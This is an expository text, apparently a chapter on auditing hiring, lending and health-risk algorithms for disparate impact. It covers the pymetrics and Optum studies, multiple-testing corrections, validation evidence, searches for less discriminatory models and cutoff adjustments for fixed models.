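Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed public test of a hiring vendor's deployed models in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained data from pymetrics, a company that assessed job applicants through online games measuring traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in the pymetrics database. An applicant who scored above 0.5 was "recommended".

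The data cover 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. When the researchers pooled all the applications, every group's impact ratio was above 0.8. The models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, a ratio of 0.90.

They then compared the groups separately for each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and its selection rate was significantly below that of the most selected group.

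| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of group's applications sent to the corrected positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

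Of the 1,746 positions, the researchers could test 772. After correction for the number of tests, 82 of those (10.62%) had adverse impact on Black applicants. These 82 positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants was 29,320.

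Pooling results across jobs can hide such gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 500 Black and 500 white people apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 70% of the Black applicants and 50% of the white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the rates are reversed for finance jobs. Overall, it recommends 60% of each group, but the impact ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.71, and the warehouse results don't help someone who wanted a finance job.

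Anyone who tests 772 positions at the 5% level should expect about 39 statistically significant differences from chance alone. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. An analyst first calculates a p-value for each test, which is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The analyst then ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit, which is its rank times 0.05 divided by the number of tests. The last p-value within its limit, and all those ranked before it, count as significant.

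With ten positions, the limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on up to 0.05. If the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.2, only the first three are significant, whereas all five would be without the correction. The method keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results at or below 5%.

The uncorrected figure of 17.6% is still useful because someone rejected for one job would normally sue over that job, without testing hundreds of others. Bommasani and colleagues add that the EEOC could pick out employers whose positions show adverse impact, so the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement.

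The researchers tested only positions for which at least 30 applicants had reported their race. That rule removes the least informative cases, but 30 is still a small number. With 15 Black and 15 white applicants, the selection rates have to differ by about 36 percentage points before z reaches 1.96, even without the correction. Many of the smaller positions that passed the test could therefore still have had a serious disparity.

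About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers could stop pymetrics from asking. The researchers did not estimate the missing data. They expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, because they could not count affected applicants who did not report their race or test positions where too few applicants reported theirs. That is plausible for the totals, but the missing answers could raise or lower the ratio for any single position.

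Many of the positions may also have been outside US law. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, while 54% had no country recorded. The results come from applying a US standard to applicants worldwide, so they do not show how many positions would have breached Title VII.

The data do not show whom employers hired. The average position drew 2,404 applications, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that recruiters were unlikely to consider people the model had not recommended. However, some employers divided the scores into three or five levels, so the 0.5 cutoff did not always match the one recruiters used. The disparity in hiring could be larger or smaller than the disparity in recommendations. The researchers also had no independent measure of applicants' ability or of how well the games predicted job performance, so they could not judge whether an employer could justify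 a disparity or had a less discriminatory alternative.

### Why earlier checks of the same vendor found no problem

Researchers at pymetrics had previously reported a reassuring average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black compared with white candidates across 52 models, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have been below 0.8, so there could still have been problems in individual jobs.

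*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an outside audit of pymetrics, which the company paid for through a university grant before the auditors delivered their findings. In the summer of 2020, the auditors inspected code for seven completed models and found that pymetrics did build models to satisfy the four-fifths rule. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by feeding in manipulated data about a client's employees, but failed.

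Before a model went into use, the company ran those checks on a group of past players, typically more than 10,000, chosen to include equal proportions from each demographic group. Wilson and colleagues warned that these players might not resemble the applicants for a particular job. They considered this a limited concern because pymetrics said it retested deployed models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but they did not audit the retesting.

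The two studies are therefore compatible. A model can pass on a balanced test group and fail on the people who apply, especially if applicants for that job differ from past players. Neither study establishes that this happened at pymetrics. But an employer that receives a vendor's certificate of fairness should ask whom the vendor tested, what cutoff it used, and whether anyone has repeated the test on the employer's own applicants.

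### Common errors

Auditors sometimes pool similar jobs to get larger samples, but pooling can hide gaps in individual positions. In the pymetrics data, the overall impact ratio for Black applicants to business and financial occupations was 0.83, yet 16 of the 115 positions tested had adverse impact after correction. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, and note that an official example for New York City's Local Law 144 appears to merge data across positions and employers.

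An employer with many small jobs can combine the evidence across jobs without pooling the applicants into one group. Suppose ten jobs each attract 20 men and 10 women, and a model passes 12 men and 4 women for each job. Taken separately, each job has a z of about 1. The Mantel–Haenszel test compares the number of women who passed for each job with the 5.3 expected if sex made no difference, then adds up the shortfalls. Across all ten jobs, 40 women passed instead of the expected 53, and z is 3.2. The test works well when the gaps run in the same direction, but in the warehouse and finance example they would cancel out.

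Pooling data from several years can hide a real gap as well as create a false one. For example, a lender might approve 50% of group A every year, but 45% of group B for three years and 35% in the fourth. If application numbers stay constant, the impact ratio is 0.85 over the four years but 0.70 in the latest year.

Leaving out small groups is also a mistake, because a larger category can hide a disparity that affects them. In the pymetrics data, Black women sent 44% of their applications to positions with adverse impact on Black women, while the corresponding figure for Black applicants as a whole was 26%. But a small group makes a poor benchmark. If all five of its applicants pass, it has the highest selection rate, and a group with a 75% pass rate fails the four-fifths rule.

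Auditors should count people as well as records when a group is small. One hospital comparison in *Same Model, Different People* is based on 43 and 31 readmissions, which came from only 38 and 24 patients. Repeat visits by one patient tend to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than visits by different people. The z test treats every record as independent, so it would overstate the certainty of the result.

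Choosing a measure after seeing the results can also make an audit misleading. The example lender fails the four-fifths rule, but the people it approves repay at similar rates, 93% in group A and 92% in group B. The lender could publish only the repayment rates to look fair, and a critic could pick the worst of a dozen measures. Before calculating anything, the auditor should write down which groups, period and decisions the audit covers, which measures it will use, and what result would require action. If a later finding calls for another measure, the auditor can add it to the report with the date and the reason.

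## Finding the cause and judging whether the disparity is justified

A lender with an impact ratio of 0.64 has to know what causes the gap before it can defend or reduce it. An auditor who cannot see inside the vendor's model can still narrow down the cause by comparing the scores with other records, such as staff decisions and later outcomes.

### Five causes and how to tell them apart

| Cause | Check | Can an output adjustment correct it? |
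|---|---|---|
| Human overrides | Compare final decisions with those the score and cutoff alone would give | No, the organisation has to change how staff decide |
| Score miscalibrated for one group | Compare outcomes at the same score | Yes, if outcomes are available for each group |
| Badly placed cutoff | Compare outcomes just above and below the cutoff with the break-even point | Yes |
| Real differences in the measured outcome | Compare base rates, after ruling out the other causes | It can change who is selected, but not the difference itself |
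| Biased label | At the same score, compare groups on a better measure of what the decision is for | Only with data on the better measure |

Checking overrides first makes sense because it requires no outcome data. The auditor applies the cutoff to the stored scores and compares the results with the final decisions. Suppose staff at the lender with 12,000 applicants approve 10% of the group A applicants whom the cutoff would decline, but 2% of those from group B. These overrides lower the impact ratio from 0.64 to 0.61, and adjusting the scores would not change how staff treat the two groups.

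The auditor then compares repayment rates at each score. If group B applicants who score 0.85 repay 91% of the time, the score understates their chances of repaying and the 0.90 cutoff wrongly excludes them. Where the law allows it, recalibrating the scores by group would fix this. If the score instead overstated group B's chances, recalibrating would widen the gap.

A calibrated score can still carry little information about one group. *The Arity of Disparity* (Caro and Nelson, 2024) cites research showing that credit scores are noisier for racial and ethnic minorities, mainly because their credit histories are shorter or less detailed. In an extreme case, the vendor might have no credit history for anyone in group B and give all 2,000 applicants the group's average score, 0.78. That score would be calibrated, but the lender would decline everyone in the group, including the 1,560 who would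 repay. To detect this, the auditor checks how well the score separates repayers from defaulters within each group. Moving the cutoff cannot supply the missing information, though a second source of data might.

A cutoff is too strict if people just below it would have been worth accepting. With the $300 gain and $700 loss used earlier, the break-even score is 0.70. Applicants who score 0.75 or 0.85 are above that, so the cutoff of 0.90 is too strict for a lender that only wants to maximise profit. The lender could not see this from the average repayment rate of everyone it approves, because that average includes its safest customers.

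Differences in repayment explain less of this gap than they seem to. In group A, 83% of applicants would repay, compared with 78% in group B. A score that predicted repayment perfectly would approve exactly those people, giving an impact ratio of 0.94. The actual ratio is much lower because the score cannot identify everyone who would repay and the cutoff is strict.

A score with a biased label can pass all of these checks.

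### The health-risk score that predicted costs

The best-documented case is the health algorithm mentioned earlier, which used spending to measure illness. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) covers 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital used the algorithm's score to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex illnesses extra help, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

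The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

The researchers also linked the scores to diagnoses and test results. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. This happened because the health system spent less on Black patients, by $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest that barriers to getting care, distrust and doctors' treatment of Black patients may all contribute.

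To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not expect as large an increase from a better model, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year the score was supposed to predict.

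The researchers got a more realistic estimate by training three models in the same way, without race, each to predict a different outcome. They then looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
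| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the outcome the model predicted nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital whose main aim is to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a mix of health and cost instead, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a later version.

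Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum, the company behind the algorithm, publicly called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use other information to select patients. That defence depends on how doctors use that information. In the study, 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. The researchers concluded that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but they reported a p-value of 0.83 for this difference, so chance could easily explain it.

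On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, asking it to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Omar writes in *Unabashed Bias* that the manufacturer defended the score's accuracy for its original purpose and called on hospitals to make sure underserved patients got effective care. Another vendor, Milliman, began testing its own risk scores for the same problem (Milliman, 2020).

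More than four years after the study, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms remained in use. Obermeyer urged public health programmes to pay only for algorithms whose developers state plainly what they predict. Under that rule, a developer whose model predicts costs could not market it as predicting "health needs". Buyers could check such a claim from the predictions, without access to the model.

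### Why moving the cutoff would hide the problem

A hospital could have responded to the study by lowering the cutoff for Black patients until enough of them entered the programme. This would have improved its selection rates, but the score would still have ranked the patients in each group by expected cost. Suppose one Black patient has six chronic conditions, rarely gets to a clinic and has an expected cost of $4,000. Another has three conditions, sees doctors regularly and has an expected cost of $9,000. As the cutoff fell, the healthier patient would qualify first. Poor and rural white patients who get less care than they need would have gained nothing, and the hospital would have had less reason to look for the underlying error.

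A second score could have fixed much of this without changing the vendor's model. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a hospital that enrolled the same number of patients from each percentile of the original score, but chose those with the worst predicted health within each percentile. The Black share of patients enrolled rose from 18.3% under random selection to 26.9%. Ignoring the original score and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health overall would have raised it only slightly more, to 29.2%.

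Auditors may not need much data to compare outcomes in this way. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports such a comparison for the same health-cost problem using 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available. Finding a better outcome to compare is harder. A lender might examine whether staff offered payment holidays more readily to one group, since that would affect who defaulted.

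When a model is trained on a biased label, adding inputs can make it worse at predicting the true outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of predicting crime from arrests. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, yet is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but can worsen its predictions of crime. Similarly, a vendor that reports higher accuracy after adding inputs may have made its model worse at predicting what its customers want to know.

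### Evidence that a hiring score is related to the job

Once an auditor has found the cause of a gap, the organisation has to judge whether it can justify the practice that caused it. In US employment cases, the usual evidence is a validation study. The Uniform Guidelines accept studies showing that scores predict job performance, that a test samples the work itself (such as a typing test for a typist), or that it measures a trait the job requires. A hiring model that scores games or CVs will usually need a study comparing its scores with job performance.

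In the simplest version, the employer gives the assessment to current staff and calculates the correlation between their scores and a measure of performance. With 200 employees, a correlation of 0.14 is statistically significant, but it means the scores account for only about 2% of the variation in performance. Someone challenging the score could reasonably ask whether such a weak relationship justifies a large disparity.

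The validation study also needs a sound measure of job performance. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a validation study partly because nobody could tell what standard supervisors had used to rank employees. If supervisors rate one group unfairly, a score that predicts their ratings will look valid because it reproduces their bias. Sales figures or error rates may be better measures if employees had similar territories or tasks.

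Vendors sometimes offer evidence that a model is accurate at something other than predicting job performance. The pymetrics models described earlier, for example, learned to tell a client's current employees from other people. An employer relying on that accuracy would know that successful applicants resembled its staff, but not that they would do the job better than the applicants it rejected.

The cutoff may need its own justification. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a case about a running test for transit police, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that a cutoff with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully. An employer might have good evidence that people who score 5 outperform those who score 2, but no evidence that people who score 3 would do the job badly.

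### Evidence that a credit score predicts default

Lenders have a clearer outcome to predict than employers. To count as statistically sound under Regulation B, a credit scoring system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, validated by accepted statistical methods and revalidated periodically. A lender that cannot yet validate a purchased system on its own customers must do so once it has enough credit experience.

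A model can pass validation overall and still fail for one group, so the lender should repeat the comparison for each group. In the example, 360 of the 400 group B applicants who scored 0.90 repaid. That is 90%, with a margin of error of about three points, so the score is accurate for them. The lender can also confirm that group B applicants who scored 0.95 repaid more often.

The lender has no such evidence for the applicants it declined, and they are the people affected by where it sets the cutoff. Besides the records from other lenders described earlier, Caro and Nelson propose looking at how these applicants repaid other kinds of loan, or making random approvals part of regulators' compliance examinations. Without such evidence, the lender can show that its score works for its customers, but not that it needs a cutoff of 0.90.

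### Looking for alternatives to a fixed model

Even a justified practice can be unlawful if the organisation refuses a less discriminatory alternative. Much of the research, including *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), looks for such alternatives among equally accurate models. An organisation that cannot retrain its model has fewer options, but it can start by considering a different cutoff.

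| Cutoff | Approved (A and B) | Impact ratio | Default rate among those approved | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 55% and 35% | 0.64 | 7.3% | $1,405,000 |
| 0.85 | 70% and 55% | 0.79 | 9.1% | $1,690,000 |
| 0.75 | 85% and 75% | 0.88 | 12.2% | $1,785,000 |

Lowering the cutoff to 0.75 would raise both the impact ratio and profit. The lender might still object that it has money for only 6,200 loans, or that its investors will not accept a default rate above 8%. Those could be legitimate reasons, but the lender would need to show that the limits are real. An employer with ten vacancies has weaker grounds to object, since lowering a cutoff only gives it more candidates to choose from.

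A second score can help with applicants near the cutoff. For instance, the lender could examine bank account data for everyone who scores between 0.75 and 0.90 and approve those with steady income. The lender would have to test the second score for disparities too.

The organisation can also test whether it needs the rules around the model. It reruns past decisions without a knockout rule, counts how many more people from each group would have passed, and estimates how they would have performed. If a rule excludes many people who score well and there is no evidence that they would perform badly, dropping the rule may be the easiest alternative to defend.

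A customer can compare vendors by having each one score the same past applicants, setting cutoffs that approve the same number of people, and comparing the resulting impact ratios and default rates. The comparison favours the existing vendor in one respect, because the customer knows which people approved under the old score defaulted, but often doesn't know whether the people approved only under a new score would have.

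A lender can equalise approval rates by choosing applicants less carefully in one group, so Caro and Nelson propose that the search limit disparities in accuracy as well as in approvals. Lenders have little official help with such choices. One participant in the interviews by Black and colleagues said regulators still offered "no concrete, crispy, guidance" on metrics.

### Proving that a better model exists

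A customer may want to know whether a fairer model is possible before it pressures a vendor or pays to switch. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), straightforward searches need the trained model or a large part of its training data. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, developed a method that needs neither. The auditor supplies data on applicants (their characteristics, groups and outcomes) and the existing model's overall error rates. The method then looks for the model f that solves this problem:

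minimise Δ(f), subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR₀ + ε₁ and FPR(f) ≤ FPR₀ + ε₂

Δ is the disparity, measured in the tests as the gap between groups in the share of good applicants turned away. FNR₀ and FPR₀ are the existing model's error rates, and ε₁ and ε₂ are any small increases in them that the auditor allows. Limiting both error rates is stricter than requiring equal accuracy, because a model could match the old one's accuracy by turning away fewer good applicants and approving more defaulters, which would cost the lender money.

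The method searches linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve anyone above a cutoff. A solver counts each candidate model's mistakes exactly and rules out whole sets of models that cannot beat the best one found so far. It reports the smallest disparity found and a lower bound on the disparity of any linear model that meets the error limits. If the two match, the auditor has proof that no linear model within those limits has a smaller disparity on those data. If no linear model can meet the limits, or the best one barely reduces the disparity, the lender has evidence that no such alternative exists.

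Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits across three public datasets, two types of existing model and three scenarios, such as a lender tightening its standards. They found a less discriminatory model in every audit, and in 14 the solver proved that it had found the best one. In one dataset of home equity loans, the gap between applicants with short and long credit histories fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points.

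On new data, the disparity still fell in 15 of the 18 audits, but the limits on errors held much less reliably. In all 12 audits on the two lending datasets, the alternative approved a larger share of defaulters than the existing model did. In one, that share rose from 34% to 62%. A lender could fairly argue that such a model is not equally effective. The method is therefore more useful for showing that a search is worthwhile than for supplying a finished replacement, and Gillis and colleagues advise lenders to treat its results that way.

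Evidence that no alternative exists covers only linear models and the inputs in the auditor's data, so a more complex model or better inputs might still yield one. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds a statistical test of whether the data contradict the assumption that no alternative exists. With few applicants, such a test will often miss a real alternative, so a lender should not treat a non-significant result as proof that none exists.

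Vendors that can retrain also need to know when to stop searching for a less discriminatory version of the model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) provides a stopping rule. As the developer trains more versions, the procedure calculates a limit on how much further retraining is likely to reduce the disparity. A customer that cannot retrain the model cannot run this procedure, but could ask the vendor for the result.

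### Fairness gains that disappear after testing

The more alternatives an organisation tries, the more likely it is to choose one that looked fair by luck. Suppose it tests ten alternatives that all have a true impact ratio of 0.75, and each measurement has an independent random error of about 0.05. The highest of the ten measured ratios will average about 0.83, so the organisation will probably think it has met the four-fifths rule even though none of the alternatives does.

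Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking* (2024), call this discrimination-hacking, after "p-hacking", which means rerunning an analysis until it gives a significant result. It can happen by accident or because a firm wants to look fair with little effort. The researchers trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women, and repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression was the least fair type on average, with a gap of 20 percentage points, while the others had gaps of 9 to 11. But in its best test, its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A firm could have made logistic regression look like the fairest type by reporting only that test.

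Gains can also disappear when the applicants change. The researchers trained models on applicants from one Boston county and tested them on applicants from a more rural area nearby. For logistic regression, the gap grew from 9 to 31 points while accuracy rose from 82% to 92%, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would have thought the model was improving.

Black, Gillis and Hall recommend that firms test fairness as rigorously as accuracy, by repeating the tests on different splits of the data and reporting confidence intervals. They also recommend that firms choose their tests in advance and record every analysis, including the ones they discard. They suggest that regulators test models on a set of hypothetical applicants that developers have not seen.

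An organisation with a fixed model faces the same risk when it compares dozens of cutoffs, rules and vendors. It can choose an alternative using applicants from one period, then test it once on applicants from a later period. If the gain disappears, it should not keep trying alternatives on the later data until one passes. Black, Gillis and Hall also want vendors to provide a simple tool for testing a model's fairness on a customer's own data, so the customer doesn't have to rely on results from someone else's applicants.

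## Methods for adjusting the output of a fixed model

An organisation that cannot change a model can still change how it uses the scores. It can move the cutoff, convert the scores before applying the cutoff, or change some decisions afterwards. Several of these methods require using each person's demographic group when deciding, and US law often forbids lenders and employers to do this.

| Method | Data needed to set it up | Uses the person's group at decision time? |
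|---|---|---|
| One moved cutoff for everyone | Scores and groups | No |
| Group-specific cutoffs | Scores and groups, plus outcomes for equal opportunity or equalized odds | Yes |
| Mapping scores to a common distribution | Scores and groups | Yes |
| Recalibration by group | Scores, groups and outcomes | Yes |
| Relabelling near the cutoff | Scores and groups | Yes |
| Cutoffs based on estimated groups | Scores, and names, addresses or similar data | Uses an estimate |
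| Averaging over group values | A model that takes the group as an input | No |
| Human review band | Scores and a second source of information | No |

The lender with 12,000 applicants illustrates the tradeoffs between the main options. At its current cutoff of 0.90, it makes 6,200 loans, expects 455 of them to default, and has an impact ratio of 0.64.

### One moved cutoff for everyone

Under a single cutoff t, the lender approves every applicant whose score S, the predicted probability of repayment, is at least t. To choose t, it uses past applicants to calculate each group's selection rate and the expected number of defaults at every possible cutoff. The expected number of defaults is the sum of 1 − S over everyone it would approve. Once it has chosen t, the lender no longer needs to know anyone's group.

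Compared with today, a cutoff of 0.85 would add 1,900 loans and 285 defaults, and raise the impact ratio to 0.79. A cutoff of 0.75 would add 3,800 loans and 760 defaults, and raise the ratio to 0.88. Everyone who gets a loan today would still get one.

Lowering a cutoff does not always reduce disparate impact. Here 20% of group B and 15% of group A score 0.85, so group B gains more. If only 5% of group B had that score, the same change would lower the selection-rate ratio from 0.64 to 0.57.

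The method causes many extra defaults because most of the new loans go to group A. To approve 400 more people from group B, the lender also has to approve 1,500 more from group A, who account for 225 of the 285 extra defaults.

### When capacity sets the cutoff

A lender with money for only 6,200 loans cannot lower its cutoff at all. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, propose a rule for choosing a single cutoff under such a limit. Their scores measure risk, and the organisation intervenes with everyone above the cutoff. It first finds the cutoff it would prefer if capacity were unlimited, by minimising

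L(t) = α × FNR(t) + β × FPR(t) + γ × Δ(t)

FNR is the share of high-risk people the organisation misses, FPR is the share of low-risk people it flags, and Δ is the gap between groups in the share of high-risk people it finds. The weights α, β and γ express how much each of these matters. Next, the organisation finds the lowest cutoff that keeps the number of interventions within capacity. It then uses the stricter of the two:

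deployed cutoff = max(capacity cutoff, preferred cutoff)

Singh and colleagues tested 9,000 configurations on income, recidivism and diabetes data. The organisation's capacity, meaning the share of people it could act on, set the cutoff in 7,275 configurations (80.8%). It did so in 98.7% of cases when capacity was 10% and in 42.1% when capacity was 40%.

These percentages depend heavily on the weights. In the main comparison, the preferred cutoff would have flagged about 99% of people, so a capacity limit of 25% was bound to override it. With a low weight on missed cases, capacity set the cutoff only 32% of the time. None of the data concerned loans, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how often capacity would set the cutoff for a lender.

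Once capacity sets the cutoff, giving fairness more weight doesn't change it. The example lender can fund only 6,200 loans, which requires a cutoff of at least 0.90. If it prefers a cutoff of 0.75, it must still use max(0.90, 0.75) = 0.90, and its impact ratio stays at 0.64. To use 0.85, it would need to fund 8,100 loans, 31% more than it can.

### Group-specific cutoffs

With group-specific cutoffs, the lender approves an applicant from group g if their score S is at least the group's cutoff t_g. To equalise selection rates, the lender chooses one approval rate for all groups, ranks the applicants within each group by score, and sets each group's cutoff at the score that gives that rate.

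If the lender lowers the cutoff to 0.85 for group B only, it approves another 400 people. Both groups then have a selection rate of 55%, for an impact ratio of 1.0, and the lender expects 60 more defaults. To reach a ratio of 0.8, it would need to approve only 180 of those 400, and would expect 27 more defaults instead of 60.

The lender can also equalise approval rates without making any more loans. With 6,200 loans for 12,000 applicants, each group's rate has to be 51.7%, so about 333 approvals move from group A applicants who score 0.90 to group B applicants who score 0.85. The lender avoids 33 defaults in group A and takes on 50 in group B, a net increase of about 17. Applicants with the same score look equally risky, so the lender needs a lottery or a second score to choose the 333 in each group whose decisions change.

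| Option | Loans | Impact ratio | Extra defaults | Change in profit | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 for all | 8,100 | 0.79 | 285 | +$285,000 | 1,500 in A, 400 in B | Nobody loses a loan |
| 0.75 for all | 10,000 | 0.88 | 760 | +$380,000 | 3,000 in A, 800 in B | Nobody loses a loan |
| 0.85 for B only | 6,600 | 1.0 | 60 | +$60,000 | 400 in B | Nobody loses a loan, but 1,500 in A are declined at a score that now suffices in B |
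| Equal rates, 6,200 loans | 6,200 | 1.0 | 17 | −$17,000 | 333 in B | 333 in A, of whom 300 would have repaid |

The options that use group membership lead to by far the fewest defaults. But the lender earns the most by lowering the cutoff for everyone, because scores of 0.75 and 0.85 are both above the break-even score of 0.70. Group-specific cutoffs are better when the number of loans or defaults is limited.

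### Why using group membership costs less

A lender that can see group membership can limit its changes to those that affect the gap. If it has to keep the number of loans at 6,200, it replaces the weakest approved applicants in group A with the strongest declined applicants in group B. Each swap raises the loan's expected default rate from 10% to 15% and costs $50. Any other swap that narrows the gap by the same amount costs at least as much.

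Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved the general result. They were studying whether courts should detain defendants before trial, but the mathematics also fits lending. If p is an applicant's probability of repaying and c is the break-even probability, the value of a decision rule D is

u = E[D × (p − c)]

Without a fairness requirement, the best rule approves everyone whose p is at least c, whatever their group. If selection rates must be equal, the lender does best by approving the same share of each group, highest scorers first. This usually requires different cutoffs for different groups. Requiring equal false positive rates also leads to group-specific cutoffs, but at different values.

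*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) extended the result to rules that allow some difference between groups, such as the four-fifths rule. It also showed that group-specific cutoffs remain the best way to equalise selection rates when the total number of approvals is fixed. Both papers assume that the score is the true probability. If the score is wrong for one group, the adjustment that is best in theory may not be best in practice.

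Lipton and colleagues also examined models that use group data in training but not when making decisions. At the same selection rates, such a model cannot be more accurate than group-specific cutoffs. In their simulated example, an employer had always hired on work experience alone, and women had less of it than men. A model trained to narrow the hiring gap without sex as an input began to use hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom the original model would have hired, and favoured some long-haired men.

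If an overlay adds points for a neighbourhood or a type of school because that feature is more common in group B, members of group A who have the feature also benefit, and members of group B who don't have it get nothing.

### Whether approval helps the people approved

The options table counts a loan as a gain, but a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one who was declined. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this by letting a repaid loan raise the borrower's credit score and a default lower it. The expected change for someone with repayment probability p is

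Δ(p) = c₊ × p + c₋ × (1 − p)

where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋, a negative number, is the loss from defaulting.

Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A borrower with a 0.85 chance of repaying gains 27.5 points on average, so the 400 extra approvals in group B would help that group. But the earlier lender with only two possible scores had to lend to 40 members of group B with a 0.2 chance of repaying to equalise its selection rates. Those borrowers would lose 70 points each on average, which would lower the average score of group B's 100 members by 28 points.

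Liu and colleagues show that requiring equal selection rates (demographic parity) or equal opportunity can leave the disadvantaged group better off, worse off or unchanged. Harm is less likely if the lender has been underestimating that group's ability to repay. Their model covers a single round of decisions. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulates repeated lending and gets a more favourable result for demographic parity. The advantaged group was worse off at first, but both groups eventually did better than at the start. A lender cannot predict the effect on its own borrowers from either result without knowing how default affects them.

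In healthcare, group-specific cutoffs can harm patients in every group. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) estimates diabetes risk for about 18,000 US adults and assumes that screening benefits anyone with a risk above 1.5%. At that cutoff, a clinic would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of white patients. To screen 85% of each group, it would have to lower the cutoff to about 1% for white patients and raise it to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some white patients would then be screened when it isn't worthwhile for them, and some Asian patients would miss screening that would benefit them.

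Unlike a lender, a clinic can screen everyone who would benefit. When money is limited, some people who would benefit have to be left out. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court, where Black residents lived further from the courthouse and so cost more to transport. A programme that aimed only to increase attendance got 730 more people to court, and about 30% of its rides went to Black residents. Raising that share to half reduced the gain to 710 people, and a city could reasonably prefer either plan.

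### Equal error rates and the randomised rule

The lender approves 61% of repayers in group A and 41% in group B. To reach equal opportunity, it could also approve 366 of the 400 group B applicants who score 0.85, which would result in 55 more defaults. It would then approve 55% of all applicants in group A and 53% in group B.

That would not satisfy equalized odds, because the lender would approve 23.9% of defaulters in group A and 25.0% in group B. This difference remains because, at that point, the score is slightly worse at separating repayers from defaulters in group B. No pair of simple cutoffs that approves 61% of repayers can remove the difference.

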